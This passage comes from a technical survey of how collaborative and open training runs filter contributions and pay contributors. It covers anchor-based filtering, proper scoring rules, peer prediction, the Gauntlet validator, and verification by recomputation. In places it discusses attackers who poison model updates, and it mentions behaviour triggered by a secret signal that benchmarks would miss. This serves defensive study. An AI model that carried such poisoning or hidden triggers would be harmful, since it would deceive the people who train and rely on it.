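With $q = 0.8$, this is about 0.90, and with five voters it rises to 0.94. But voting helps only when people are right more than half the time. If listeners find an accent hard to follow and judge it correctly only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right just 35% of the time. Voting also fails to correct mistakes that people share, such as those caused by a misleading instruction, and adding voters does not help much.

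### Anchor examples for private data

In federated learning, the contributors have to grade their own private examples. If each of them chose its own cut-off, a hospital with careless records might keep examples that another would throw away. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Data Quality in Federated Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models*, set a common standard with a few trusted examples, called anchors. The procedure prepares data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular use:

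1. The server sends every contributor the same starting model and a small public validation set.
2. Each contributor scores its own examples with an agreed formula.
3. The server scores 10 anchors with the same formula and sends out their average as the cut-off.
4. Each contributor discards its examples that fall below the cut-off, and federated training begins.

Zhao and colleagues tested this with 20 simulated contributors and 16,000 medical questions and answers. They spoiled 40% of these examples by cutting answers short, deleting words from them or swapping them between questions. They tried four scores. The first is each example's perplexity. The second, question-answer fit, measures how much the question helps the model predict the answer. The third, influence, estimates each example's effect on the loss on the public validation set. The fourth measures how well the model predicts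 an answer after seeing a few sample questions and answers.

The table gives the average accuracy of the finished model on medical multiple-choice questions, for evenly divided data and two uneven divisions.

| Training data | Even | Uneven, first | Uneven, second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including spoiled examples | 0.348 | 0.396 | 0.399 |
| Only the unspoiled examples | 0.440 | 0.417 | 0.413 |
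| Filtered by perplexity | 0.362 | 0.374 | 0.199 |
| Filtered by question-answer fit | 0.443 | 0.444 | 0.414 |
| Filtered by influence | 0.373 | 0.423 | 0.424 |
| Filtered using sample questions | 0.437 | 0.448 | 0.426 |

Filtering by perplexity did worse than no filter in both uneven divisions, and by a wide margin in the second, although Zhao and colleagues conclude that their scores consistently improve on unfiltered data. When GPT-4 graded the model's written answers, three of the four scores led to worse answers than no filter in the second uneven division. Question-answer fit was the only score that beat the unfiltered data on both measures every time. It is also well suited to detecting swapped answers, which made up more than a third of the spoiled examples. Several filters beat training on only the unspoiled examples, so either they also removed some weak originals or the results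 vary a lot by chance.

Using the anchors' average as the cut-off rejects about half of all good examples, if the anchors are typical good examples and their scores spread evenly around the average. The average of only 10 anchors is also uncertain. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off based on a typical set of 10 could reject between about 38% and 62% of good examples. An organiser who wanted to keep 90% of good examples could set the cut-off near the 10th percentile of the anchors' scores, but would need far more than 10 anchors to estimate that percentile well.

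*Data Quality Control in Federated Instruction-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), which tests a related method, reports that results hardly depended on the exact cut-off. With randomly divided data, filtering beat plain averaging even when nobody had spoiled any examples. Hospital E could fare worse if all 10 anchors describe typical older patients, because a model that predicts E's cases poorly could give many of the hospital's correct records scores below the cut-off. The server would not see which records E had discarded, and it could not check whether a less honest contributor had discarded any.

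## Payment rules that make honest contribution worthwhile

Besides filtering contributions, an organiser can use payments to change what contributors choose to send. This helps most when the organiser can't check a contribution directly, as when a hospital grades its own records without sharing them with the server. The goal is a formula under which contributors earn the most by working carefully and reporting the result truthfully. Meteorologists developed formulas of this kind in the 1950s to get honest forecasts, according to *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021).

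### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $p$ but is free to report any probability $r$. The organiser waits to see whether the event happens, then pays according to the report and the outcome. Under a proper scoring rule, the forecaster expects the most money from reporting $r = p$. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, lists several, including these two:

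$$\text{quadratic: } s_i = a + b\,r_i - \frac{b}{2}\sum_j r_j^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic: } s_i = a + b\log r_i$$

Here $i$ is the outcome that occurred, $r_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave it, and the organiser chooses the constants $a$ and $b$.

With two possible outcomes, the quadratic payment is a constant minus $b$ times the squared error, which is $(1-r)^2$ if the event happens and $r^2$ if it doesn't. The forecaster therefore wants the lowest expected squared error:

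$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The report $r$ does not affect $p(1-p)$, and the other term is zero only when $r = p$. Under the logarithmic rule, the derivative of the expected payment with respect to $r$ is $b\left[\frac{p}{r} - \frac{1-p}{1-r}\right]$, which is also zero at $r = p$. The table shows both rules for a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7, with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$.

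| Report | Expected squared error | Expected logarithmic payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | −0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | −0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −∞ |

The last entry is infinite because a report of 1.0 assigns zero probability to the other outcome, and the logarithmic rule sets no limit on the penalty if that outcome occurs. The quadratic penalty has a maximum, so a deposit can cover it.

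### A cut-off that punishes honesty

Suppose the organiser still measures squared error but accepts the forecaster only if the error is at most 0.04. An honest report of 0.7 has an error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the organiser always rejects it. Any report from 0.8 to 1.0 has an error of at most 0.04 if the event happens, so the organiser accepts it 70% of the time.

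A more lenient cut-off distorts reports in the other direction. At 0.25, the honest report passes 70% of the time, but a report of 0.5, which contains no information, always passes. In both cases the measure of error is sound, and the distortion comes from turning it into a yes-or-no decision.

Averaging over many forecasts reduces the incentive to misreport but doesn't remove it. Suppose 100 independent events each have a 70% chance of happening, and the cut-off for the average error is 0.24. A forecaster who always reports 0.7 passes about 95% of the time, and one who always reports 1.0 passes only about 11% of the time. But one who always reports 0.6 passes nearly 99% of the time.

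Rank cut-offs have a similar effect. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* notes that most real forecasting contests give prizes only to the top-ranked entrants, which encourages competitors to take big risks instead of reporting what they believe. It adds that researchers have observed this in practice. Abernethy and Frongillo (2011), in *A Collaborative Mechanism for Crowdsourcing Prediction Problems*, criticise the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in predicting film ratings. A 9.9% improvement earned nothing, and a 20% improvement would have earned no more than the same $1 million.

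An organiser who needs a cut-off to protect the model can still pay in proportion to the score and use the cut-off only to decide which contributions go into the model. This works as long as contributors care about the payment and not about acceptance itself.

### Paying for the fall in loss

Machine learning researchers use scoring rules as loss functions, as *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) points out, so the same idea can pay for improvements to a model. The first step is to let many people work on one forecast. In Hanson's market scoring rule, there is always a current public forecast, and anyone may change it. Whoever does so receives the score of the new forecast and pays the score of the old one:

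$$x_t = s(r_t) - s(r_{t-1})$$

Participants can't change the previous forecast, so the amount they owe for it doesn't affect which new forecast is best for them to report. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5, and the organiser uses the logarithmic rule with $b$ set to \$100. One person raises the forecast to 0.7, then another raises it to 0.9. If the event happens, the first earns \$100 $\ln(0.7/0.5)$, or about \$34, and the second earns about \$25. If it doesn't, they lose about \$51 and \$110. In both cases, the 0.7 forecast cancels out of the total payment, which depends only on the first and last forecasts. The organiser can lose at most about \$69, however many people take part.

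Abernethy and Frongillo replace the forecast with a model and the event with a test set that the organiser reveals at the end. A contributor who changes the model from $\theta_{t-1}$ to $\theta_t$ makes a profit equal to the fall in loss on the test data $X$, and these profits add up to the total improvement:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[L(\theta_{t-1}; X) - L(\theta_t; X)\right] = L(\theta_0; X) - L(\theta_T; X)$$

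For example, if a unit of loss is worth $100 and three contributors take the loss from 0.80 to 0.60, then to 0.65, then to 0.50, the first receives $20, the second pays $5 and the third receives $15. The organiser pays $30 in total for an improvement of 0.30. This is the loss score from the hospital example converted to money, but the organiser computes it only after contributions have closed.

A contributor who owes money may refuse to pay, so each must first deposit enough to cover the largest possible loss. For linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, Abernethy and Frongillo make the deposit proportional to how far the contributor moves the parameters. The deposit partly replaces a size limit, because it makes large updates expensive without forbidding them. They also suggest vouchers for the first participants, who may hesitate to put money in.

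The payments depend heavily on the order of arrival. If two contributors have identical data, the first to arrive gets the whole payment, whereas Shapley payments would split it. When one clinic sends data only on diseased hearts and the other only on healthy hearts, neither wants to go first, because the first loses 0.1 and the second gains 0.5.

Richardson, Filos-Ratsikas and Faltings (2019), in *Rewarding High-Quality Data via Influence for Linear Regression*, pay for individual training examples by their influence, which is a leave-one-out score measured on the test loss. They prove that a contributor who expects everyone else to be honest does best by being honest too. They also work out what happens when some contributors invent their data. Let $p$ now be the honest share of $n$ examples, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between the predictions of a model trained on honest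 data and one trained on invented data. With an independent test set, the expected influence of one more example is approximately

$$\text{honest: } \frac{2d(1-p)^2}{n}, \qquad \text{invented: } -\frac{2dp(1-p)}{n}$$

Contributors who invent examples always lose money, so they are better off not taking part. But the payment for an honest example shrinks towards zero as the share of honest examples approaches 100%, because another good example then corrects little. The organiser therefore has to scale up the payments to cover the cost of collecting real data.

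If the test set itself comes from contributors, honest examples earn more than invented ones only when

$$p > \frac{1}{2} + \frac{R_{\text{honest}} - R_{\text{invented}}}{2d}$$

where each $R$ is the error that remains when the right model predicts that kind of data. Real measurements are noisy, while invented ones can be perfectly regular. If $R_{\text{honest}}$ is 0.2, $R_{\text{invented}}$ is zero and $d$ is 1, honesty pays better only if more than 60% of the examples are honest.

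### Deposits and refunds

Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, design two payment schemes for strangers who train a public model together. Both run as programs on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. Such a program can't force anyone to pay a fine later, so contributors pay a deposit in advance. The first scheme has a sponsor:

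1. The sponsor deposits a bounty and divides a secret test set into 100 parts. For each part it publishes a digital fingerprint, which would expose any later change.
2. The program picks 10 parts at random, and the sponsor must reveal them.
3. Each contributor deposits one unit of currency and submits data, and the program updates the model.
4. At the end, the sponsor reveals the other 90 parts. The program returns each deposit, plus the fall in loss or minus the rise.

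The program caps the loss at 1, so the deposit covers the worst case. For a bounty of $B$ units, it repeats the payment step $B$ times and drops anyone who can no longer afford a full deposit. Dropping people also keeps a contributor from collecting repeatedly for repairing damage done by a partner. Once the partner is dropped, the program compares the repaired model with the one from before the damage.

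The early reveal protects contributors from a sponsor who fills the test set with wrong labels, submits matching data under another name and collects the honest contributors' deposits. If 30 of the 100 parts are corrupt, the chance that all 10 revealed parts are clean is about 2%, but it rises to 58% if only five are corrupt, so a sponsor who corrupts just a few parts would often go unnoticed.

The unspent part of the bounty stays locked in the program permanently, so the sponsor has no reason to rig the test for a refund. This safeguard is expensive. If the model's loss falls from 0.5 to 0.3, contributors receive 20% of the bounty and the other 80% stays locked.

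The second scheme needs no test set because it checks labels against the model itself. A contributor submits an example with a label and a deposit. After a waiting period, such as a week, the contributor gets the deposit back if the current model's prediction matches the label. Otherwise, contributors who have already earned refunds can claim shares of the deposit in proportion to how many of their own examples have passed. During the waiting period, others can correct a bad label by submitting the same example with the right one.

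Harris and Waggoner simulated this with film reviews. An attacker spent about twice as much on deposits as an honest contributor and submitted data about a sixth as often. The model stayed accurate and the honest contributor made a profit. But they warn that contributors may submit only examples the model already gets right, and that people can lose money on ambiguous ones. The examples the model currently gets wrong would improve it most, but under this scheme they are also the riskiest to submit. Hospital E would risk its deposit on every unusual scan. In a follow-up, *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, Harris (2020) cautions that with badly chosen settings, participants could lose their deposits while the model becomes less accurate.

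### Paying for agreement between contributors

Often there is no trustworthy test set and no outcome to wait for. In those cases, peer prediction can pay contributors according to how their reports relate to other people's. The simplest version pays a fixed amount when two people give the same answer, but it fails when the true answer is unusual.

Suppose reviewers check training examples for faults, and 90% of their reports so far read "fine". Faults are easy to miss, so a reviewer who spots one thinks there is only a 20% chance that a second reviewer will report it. If reviewers are paid a fixed amount for matching answers, this reviewer expects to earn more by reporting "fine". *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) solves this by paying more for matches on rare answers. A match on answer $r$ earns $C/R[r]$, where $C$ is a constant and $R[r]$ is the share of earlier reports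 that gave that answer. The table shows the expected payment for each report when $C = 1$ and the second reviewer is honest.

| What the reviewer saw | Simple matching: "fine" | Simple matching: "faulty" | Peer Truth Serum: "fine" | Peer Truth Serum: "faulty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0.91 | 0.09 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| A fault | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Did not look | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

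Under the new rule, honest reports earn the most in both cases, and someone who didn't look can expect to earn 1.00 whatever they report. The organiser can subtract 1 from every payment so that such a person expects to earn nothing. The method requires that seeing something raises a reviewer's estimate of how often others will report it, and by a larger factor than it raises their estimate for any other answer. It also requires that reviewers don't collude. If they all agreed to report "faulty", each would earn 10 per report until the published share of "faulty" reports rose to reflect this, compared with an average of 1.11 for honest work.

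Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, extend the idea to whole datasets. For each possible state of the world $\theta$, the organiser calculates its probability given contributor $i$'s data $D_i$ and its probability given everyone else's data $D_{-i}$, and combines them:

$$\text{score}_i = \log \sum_\theta \frac{p(\theta \mid D_i)\,p(\theta \mid D_{-i})}{p(\theta)}$$

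Chen and colleagues assume that the datasets are related only through $\theta$. The sum then equals the factor by which $D_i$ multiplies the probability of the others' data. The score is therefore a logarithmic scoring rule with the others' data as the event being predicted, and honest reporting maximizes the expected score for the same reason as before.

For example, suppose a drug is initially equally likely to work or not. One hospital's records make it 80% likely that the drug works, and the other hospitals' records will point to the right answer with 90% certainty. The hospital therefore expects the others to agree with it 74% of the time. It scores 0.39 if they agree and −0.65 if they don't, for an average of 0.12. If it submits every record twice to look more informative, the organiser calculates a 94% chance that the drug works instead of 80%, and the hospital's expected score falls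 to 0.08. A hospital without any data scores zero.

Negative payments would drive people away, so Chen and colleagues rescale the scores to run from zero to a maximum, but this also pays people who have nothing to offer. Scores in the example range from −1.61 to 0.59, so a contributor with no data gets 73% of the maximum payment, while the honest hospital averages 79%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that fake accounts make it worse. Their formula also requires the organiser to calculate the probabilities of $\theta$, which is feasible for simple statistical models but not for a large neural network.

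### Peer prediction for model updates and text

Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, avoid that calculation by reducing each update to plus and minus signs. Every parameter becomes a question with two answers, up or down. The server pairs two contributors and pays for agreement on the same parameter, minus agreement between answers about two different parameters:

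$$\text{payment} = \mathbb{1}[r_1^k = r_2^k] - \mathbb{1}[r_1^{u} = r_2^{v}]$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answers match and 0 otherwise, and $k$, $u$ and $v$ are different parameters. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit or chance. Suppose the right answer is "up" for half of the parameters and each honest contributor is right 80% of the time, independently. Two honest contributors' answers match 68% of the time on the same parameter and 50% of the time on different parameters, so each earns 0.18 on average. Someone who always answers "up" or guesses earns 0 on average, and someone who reverses every sign earns −0.18.

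Witt and colleagues found the same pattern when contributors fine-tuned small add-on modules for language models in four fields: general language, finance, medicine and code. Honest updates received the highest rewards, free riders received almost nothing, and reversed updates received strongly negative rewards. An older rule, Correlated Agreement, gave the full reward to a contributor who reversed the signs of its updates, because the rule rewards any consistent statistical relationship. In a factory test with five contributors and 672 images of circuit boards, the new method gave the contributor with poor data a lower reward.

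The method requires most contributors to be honest, because if everyone reversed their signs, they would agree just as often and still earn 0.18. Witt and colleagues argue that uneven data do not break the method, since with only two possible answers each contributor just has to be right more than half the time. Honesty is then profitable, but the pay may be very low. If hospital E's signs match the best direction for the shared model 55% of the time, it earns 0.03 when paired with a general hospital, a sixth of what two general hospitals earn from each other. If they match less than half the time, hospital E would earn more by reversing the signs of its honest update.

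Exact matches between written answers are too rare to be useful. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses a language model to estimate the probability of one participant's answer $A_t$, with and without another participant's answer $A_s$ as context. The participant who gave $A_s$ scores $\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$, which has the same form as the score for datasets. The method is used to evaluate and train language models.

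Language models also give paid workers a new way to cheat. Two workers who paste in answers from the same model may agree closely without doing any work, and a simple agreement score would reward them. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to address this.

The reward can be data instead of money. *A Cramér-von Mises Approach to Incentivizing Truthful Data Sharing* (2025) scores each contributor's dataset by comparing it with the others. In its federated version, contributors receive a random selection of everyone else's data, and those with better scores receive more. This might suit hospitals, which often join such projects because they have too little data of their own, but it gives up the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

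### When the guarantees fail

Paying contributors by how much they reduce the loss on a test set rewards them for fitting that set, so it has to represent what the organiser wants. Chen and colleagues warn that a biased test set can encourage people to bias their data to match. Hospital E, which scored −0.002, would have to pay for sending an honest update. It could avoid the charge by leaving or by training only on its few typical patients.

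Collusion matters less when the organiser has good test data. Two partners who take turns damaging and repairing the model gain nothing if each pays in full for the damage they cause, because their combined payment depends only on the first and last models. Peer prediction has no test data to check answers against. Its proofs typically show that honesty is the best response to honest peers, but a group that agrees on a false answer can earn as much or more. Chen and colleagues also assume that the organiser can verify identities, since otherwise one person could submit several datasets and collect several payments.

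All these rules also assume that contributors care only about the payment. Hanson assumes that forecasters want the highest average payment and have no other stake in the outcome. Someone who dislikes risk may report closer to 0.5 than they believe, because a report of 0.5 earns the same quadratic payment whatever the outcome. A competitor who would gain $10,000 from a broken model won't be put off by losing a $100 deposit. A deposit large enough to deter that competitor might exclude most honest volunteers.

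*Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2024) shows that differences in data alone can give contributors an outside interest in manipulating their updates, even when none of them is hostile. Hospital E wants a model that works for its own patients, and it may exaggerate its update to counter the influence of the four general hospitals. If the general hospitals do the same, the updates no longer reflect anyone's data accurately. The paper proposes payments between contributors that add up to zero, so the organiser needs no extra money, and proves that these payments make honest reporting approximately the best choice.

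## How open training runs score anonymous contributors

An open training run has to test strangers' work, protect the model and divide the money within minutes. Lidin and colleagues built a scoring system called Gauntlet to do this and used it to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model. Peers in such a run all draw their training examples from the same public collection, so no honest peer is as unusual as hospital E. The main difficulty is telling which peers did useful work.

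### One round of Gauntlet

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Each peer trains on data that the validator has assigned to it, and on other data if it wants to.
2. During a short window at the end of the round, the peer uploads a compressed pseudo-gradient to cloud storage that everyone can read. The validator ignores early and late uploads.
3. The validator runs cheap checks on many peers and expensive tests on a few, chosen at random.
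4. It updates the scores and posts each peer's share of the reward on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays the peers in tokens.
5. The 15 peers with the highest scores enter the average, and every peer applies the resulting update to its own copy of the model.

The main expensive test is a loss score like the one in the hospital example. For peer $p$ with pseudo-gradient $\Delta_p$, and a small random sample $D$ of the training data, it is

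$$\text{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta_p, D)$$

The step size $\beta$ is smaller than the one used in training, because a single peer's update is noisier than an average of 15. Suppose a step of size $\beta$ along some update changes the loss by $-0.3\beta + 0.4\beta^2$, where the second term comes from overshooting. A full step ($\beta = 1$) raises the loss by 0.1, but a half step lowers it by 0.05. Lidin and colleagues found that large steps tended to give negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

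Even with small steps, the same peer can get very different scores in consecutive rounds without changing anything. The order of peers within a round is more reliable, and peers who process more data tend to rank higher. The validator therefore keeps only the order and feeds it into OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games. The rating carries over from round to round, so the validator can compare peers it has never tested together.

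Ranks also solve the problem that equally good updates score lower as training goes on. Loss scores of 0.010, 0.008 and 0.002 early in the run give the same order as 0.0010, 0.0008 and 0.0002 later. But ranks don't show the size of the differences, and if every peer tested in a round submits a useless update, one of them still ranks first.

Lidin and colleagues tested the rating in a simulation with three peers, none of which was trying to cheat. One processed 800,000 tokens per round, one processed the standard 400,000, and one paused for three rounds and then continued from an outdated model. The raw scores fluctuated, but the ratings soon separated the three.

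### Checking for real work

Because everyone can see the uploads, a peer could copy someone else's, or submit one update under several names. Gauntlet counters this with the assigned data. Training on particular examples usually lowers the loss on them more than on other examples, so the validator measures the loss score on both the peer's assigned data and random data. It then updates a running work score:

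$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\text{sign}\big[\text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{assigned}}) - \text{LossScore}_p(D_{\text{random}})\big]$$

The sign is 1 if the peer's update improved the model more on its assigned data and −1 if it improved the model more on the random data. The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old results lose weight. A peer that passes the comparison a fraction $q$ of the time has an average work score of $2q - 1$, so a score of 0.8 means passing 90% of the time. A copier should pass about half the time and average zero, as should a free rider like hospital F, which sends random noise.

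A single reading of the work score is weak evidence, though. If $\gamma$ were 0.9, a copier's score would typically vary by about 0.23 around zero and be positive about half the time.

### Cheap checks

Validators can run the compute-heavy tests on only a few peers per round, five in the 1.2-billion-parameter run. If 25 peers were competing, each would be tested every five rounds on average and would have about an 11% chance of going ten rounds without a test. The lighter checks cover more peers, including the current top 15 in every round.

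The validator checks that an upload exists, arrived on time and has the right format. It also checks that the peer's copy of the model is up to date. Each peer sends two values from every block of parameters, and the validator compares these $N$ values with its own:

$$\text{SyncScore} = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\text{validator}} - \theta_i^{\text{peer}}\right|$$

In this run, every update moved each parameter up or down by exactly the learning rate $\alpha$, so a peer that missed one update has a score of 1. The cut-off of 3 is meant to catch peers that are more than about three updates behind. The count is approximate because a parameter that moves up and then down ends where it started. A peer would exceed the cut-off after missing four updates if each parameter kept moving in the same direction, or about 15 if the directions were random, and real training is somewhere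 in between.

Each time a peer fails any of these checks, the validator multiplies its work score by 0.75. After four failures, a work score of 0.8 falls to

$$0.8 \times 0.75^4 \approx 0.25$$

Recovery can take much longer. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the peer would need 13 passes in a row to get back to 0.8, or about 65 rounds if the validator tested it every fifth round. An honest peer with a bad internet connection could therefore lose its place in four rounds and need about 65 to regain it.

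The penalty for failing the checks also raises negative work scores instead of lowering them. For example, multiplying −0.8 by 0.75 four times gives about −0.25.

### From scores to payment

The final score is the work score times the OpenSkill rating. To turn the scores into shares of the reward, the validator subtracts the lowest score from each one, squares the results and divides by their total:

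$$x_p = \frac{(\text{score}_p - \text{lowest score})^2}{\sum_k (\text{score}_k - \text{lowest score})^2}$$

Suppose three peers have scores of 1, 2 and 3. Subtracting the lowest leaves 0, 1 and 2, and squaring gives 0, 1 and 4. The peers earn 0%, 20% and 80% of the reward. Without the squaring, they would earn 0%, 33% and 67%.

Lidin and colleagues square each peer's margin above the lowest score to encourage people to run one strong peer instead of many weak ones. Someone with ten GPUs could register ten peers, each with a margin of $m$, and collect a reward proportional to $10m^2$. A single peer using all ten GPUs earns more only if its margin exceeds $\sqrt{10}\,m$, or about $3.2m$. The rating depends on ranks, so ten times the computing power does not guarantee a margin that large.

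The shares also depend on the weakest peer. If a newcomer with a score of 0 joins the three peers above, their shares become 7%, 29% and 64%. The top peer loses a fifth of its income although its work hasn't changed.

Only the top 15 peers are included in the model's average, each with a weight of 1/15, but the sixteenth peer can still earn tokens. Paying peers outside the top 15 avoids some of the all-or-nothing incentives of a prize contest, although the squaring brings part of them back.

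In principle, several validators share control. Each puts its own tokens at risk, and the blockchain combines their scores. In the current version, however, the validator with the most tokens at stake chooses the list of 15 peers for everyone.

### The 1.2-billion-parameter run

The run lasted 20,000 rounds and used FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The table compares the resulting model with one of similar size that Lidin and colleagues trained conventionally for the same number of steps. HellaSwag tests how well a model predicts what happens next in everyday situations, PIQA tests physical common sense, and ARC-Easy contains school science questions.

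| | Tokens | HellaSwag | PIQA | ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open run | 100–200 billion (estimate) | 51.0 | 71.4 | 59.2 |
| Conventional training | 120 billion | 51.0 | 71.9 | 58.9 |

The open and conventional runs produced about equally good models, but the open run may have needed more data. Its standard script processed about 400,000 tokens per peer per round, or 120 billion tokens for 15 peers over the whole run. Peers could process more, and nobody could measure how much they did. At the upper estimate, the open run used two-thirds more text than the conventional one.

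During the first half of the run, the loss fell faster than in conventional training. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that the payments led peers to process more data or tune their settings.

They admit two main weaknesses. Some malicious behaviour may not affect any of the scores, and a peer with a good score can send one very harmful update before its score falls. An extremely large update could ruin the average in a single round. To limit this, they scale all accepted updates to the same length before averaging, then keep only the sign of each entry in the average. They report that the scaling greatly reduced the influence of bad peers and had no effect on training in a simulation where every peer cooperated.

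Gauntlet also depends on a cloud storage company and requires all peers to have the same model. In an earlier version, the peers' copies could become different, which made it hard to tell whether a poor score came from poor work or from a difference between the copies.

### Covenant-72B

The second model, Covenant-72B, is 60 times as large as the first and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Lidin and colleagues kept the loss test, the ratings and the comparison between assigned and random data, but now allowed the data assigned to different peers to overlap. Each submission came from 30 training steps, which took 20 minutes, and communication took about 70 seconds more.

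The system now scales updates relative to their median size instead of giving them all the same length. This probably suits the new merging method, which is a plain average without the final sign step. The overall size of that average determines how far the model moves, whereas it had no effect when only the signs were used.

Anyone could register, but few people own the necessary hardware. In the earlier run, a single Nvidia H100 data-centre GPU could process more than the standard amount of data in a round. Each peer in Covenant-72B was expected to have at least eight B200s, a newer and more powerful GPU.

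The system accepted an average of 16.9 submissions from 24.4 active peers, leaving out about 31%. The published figures don't show how many of these were dishonest, late, faulty, scored too low by a noisy test, or left out only because of the 20-place limit.

The count of at least 70 participants comes from identity numbers on the blockchain. Lidin and colleagues call it a lower bound because an identity number can pass from one owner to another. But one person can also hold several identity numbers, so there could have been fewer than 70 people.

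Participation was sometimes lower than the organisers had planned, so they held the learning rate constant for 13,500 steps (450 rounds, or nearly a week of training) to fit in the planned amount of data.

The next table compares Covenant-72B with INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet by approved contributors, and with two models trained in data centres, K2 from the LLM360 project and Meta's Llama 2. MMLU tests academic knowledge, ARC-Challenge contains harder science questions, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

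| | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 | 75.9 |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 | 63.3 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two data-centre models, although it was trained on less text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models differ in data and training methods.

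These results show that an open run can produce a good model, but they are poor evidence that the filter stopped attackers. Perhaps nobody seriously attacked the run, or averaging may have diluted any bad updates that the filter accepted. If three of 17 accepted updates had been worthless, the useful part of the average would have shrunk by about 18%, which would slow training but might not show up in a benchmark. Behaviour that appears only after a secret signal wouldn't show up either. A proper test would add known attackers and compare runs with and without the filter.

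*Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists as an open question whether the median and the trimmed mean keep their guarantees for models this large. Another unsolved problem it lists is how to design payment rules that take few resources to enforce and are hard to manipulate.

### Random recomputation

Instead of estimating how useful an update is, an organiser can have someone repeat the computation and see whether the results match. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, let the peers do this themselves, without a trusted server:

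1. A public random number determines which examples each peer must use. Each peer computes its gradient and publishes a digital fingerprint of it.
2. The peers jointly generate another random number, which nobody can predict or control. It selects a few validators and the peers they must check.
3. Each validator recomputes the selected peer's gradient instead of doing its own training in the next step. If the fingerprints differ, it accuses the peer.
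4. All the others repeat the computation. They ban the accused peer if the accusation is correct and the accuser if it is false.

Some offences, such as refusing to send data, can't be checked by recomputing a result. A peer can then have the offender removed by agreeing to leave as well. Attackers in the minority can't gain from this rule. If seven of 16 peers are malicious and one of them uses it to remove an honest peer, six of the remaining 14 are malicious, and the attackers' share falls from 43.8% to 42.9%.

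Gorbunov and colleagues tested the method on an image model with that mix of peers. The seven attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then all attacked at every step until they were banned. The other peers usually banned all seven within 150 steps. With one validator per step, the model recovered from every type of attack except one, in which the attackers kept their updates within the normal range of variation. With two validators, which used an eighth of the total computing power, it recovered from that one too. Without an attack, the final accuracy was at most 0.6% lower than in ordinary training.

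Random checks work well against repeated cheating but often miss a single attack. With one validator among 16 peers, the chance that an honest validator checks a given attacker in any one step is about 1 in 27. The method therefore also uses robust averaging to limit the damage from each step, which addresses the second weakness of Gauntlet. Newcomers must do a certain amount of honest work before their gradients count, so a person who wants many identities has to pay for the computing behind each one.

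### Exact recomputation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to settle disputes without repeating a whole training run. A client gives the same job to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee with little computing power finds the first point where they disagree and recomputes only that part.

Suppose the job has 8,000 training steps and each provider saved 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The referee compares the checkpoints' fingerprints and finds the first 400-step stretch that ends with different fingerprints. The providers repeat those steps and save 20 more checkpoints, which narrows the dispute to 20 steps. Repeating those 20 steps identifies the single step where the results first differ. In total, each provider repeats 420 of the 8,000 steps, or about 5%.

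A single step of a large model is still too much for the referee to recompute, so the providers send fingerprints of every operation within it. The referee recomputes the first operation on which they disagree, such as multiplying a matrix by a vector. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them are dishonest, the referee accepts one of their wrong results.

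The method works only if honest providers get identical results, but they normally don't on different hardware. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can affect the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,001. According to *Verde*, Gensyn's summary of the system it developed, even two Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the H100, can produce different results.

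Arun and colleagues wrote a software library that fixes the order of operations. It slows the training of a language model with about a billion parameters by around 60%. Having two providers do the training doubles the computing, so the total is roughly 3.2 times that of ordinary training. A cryptographic proof of correct training would take at least 10,000 times as much.

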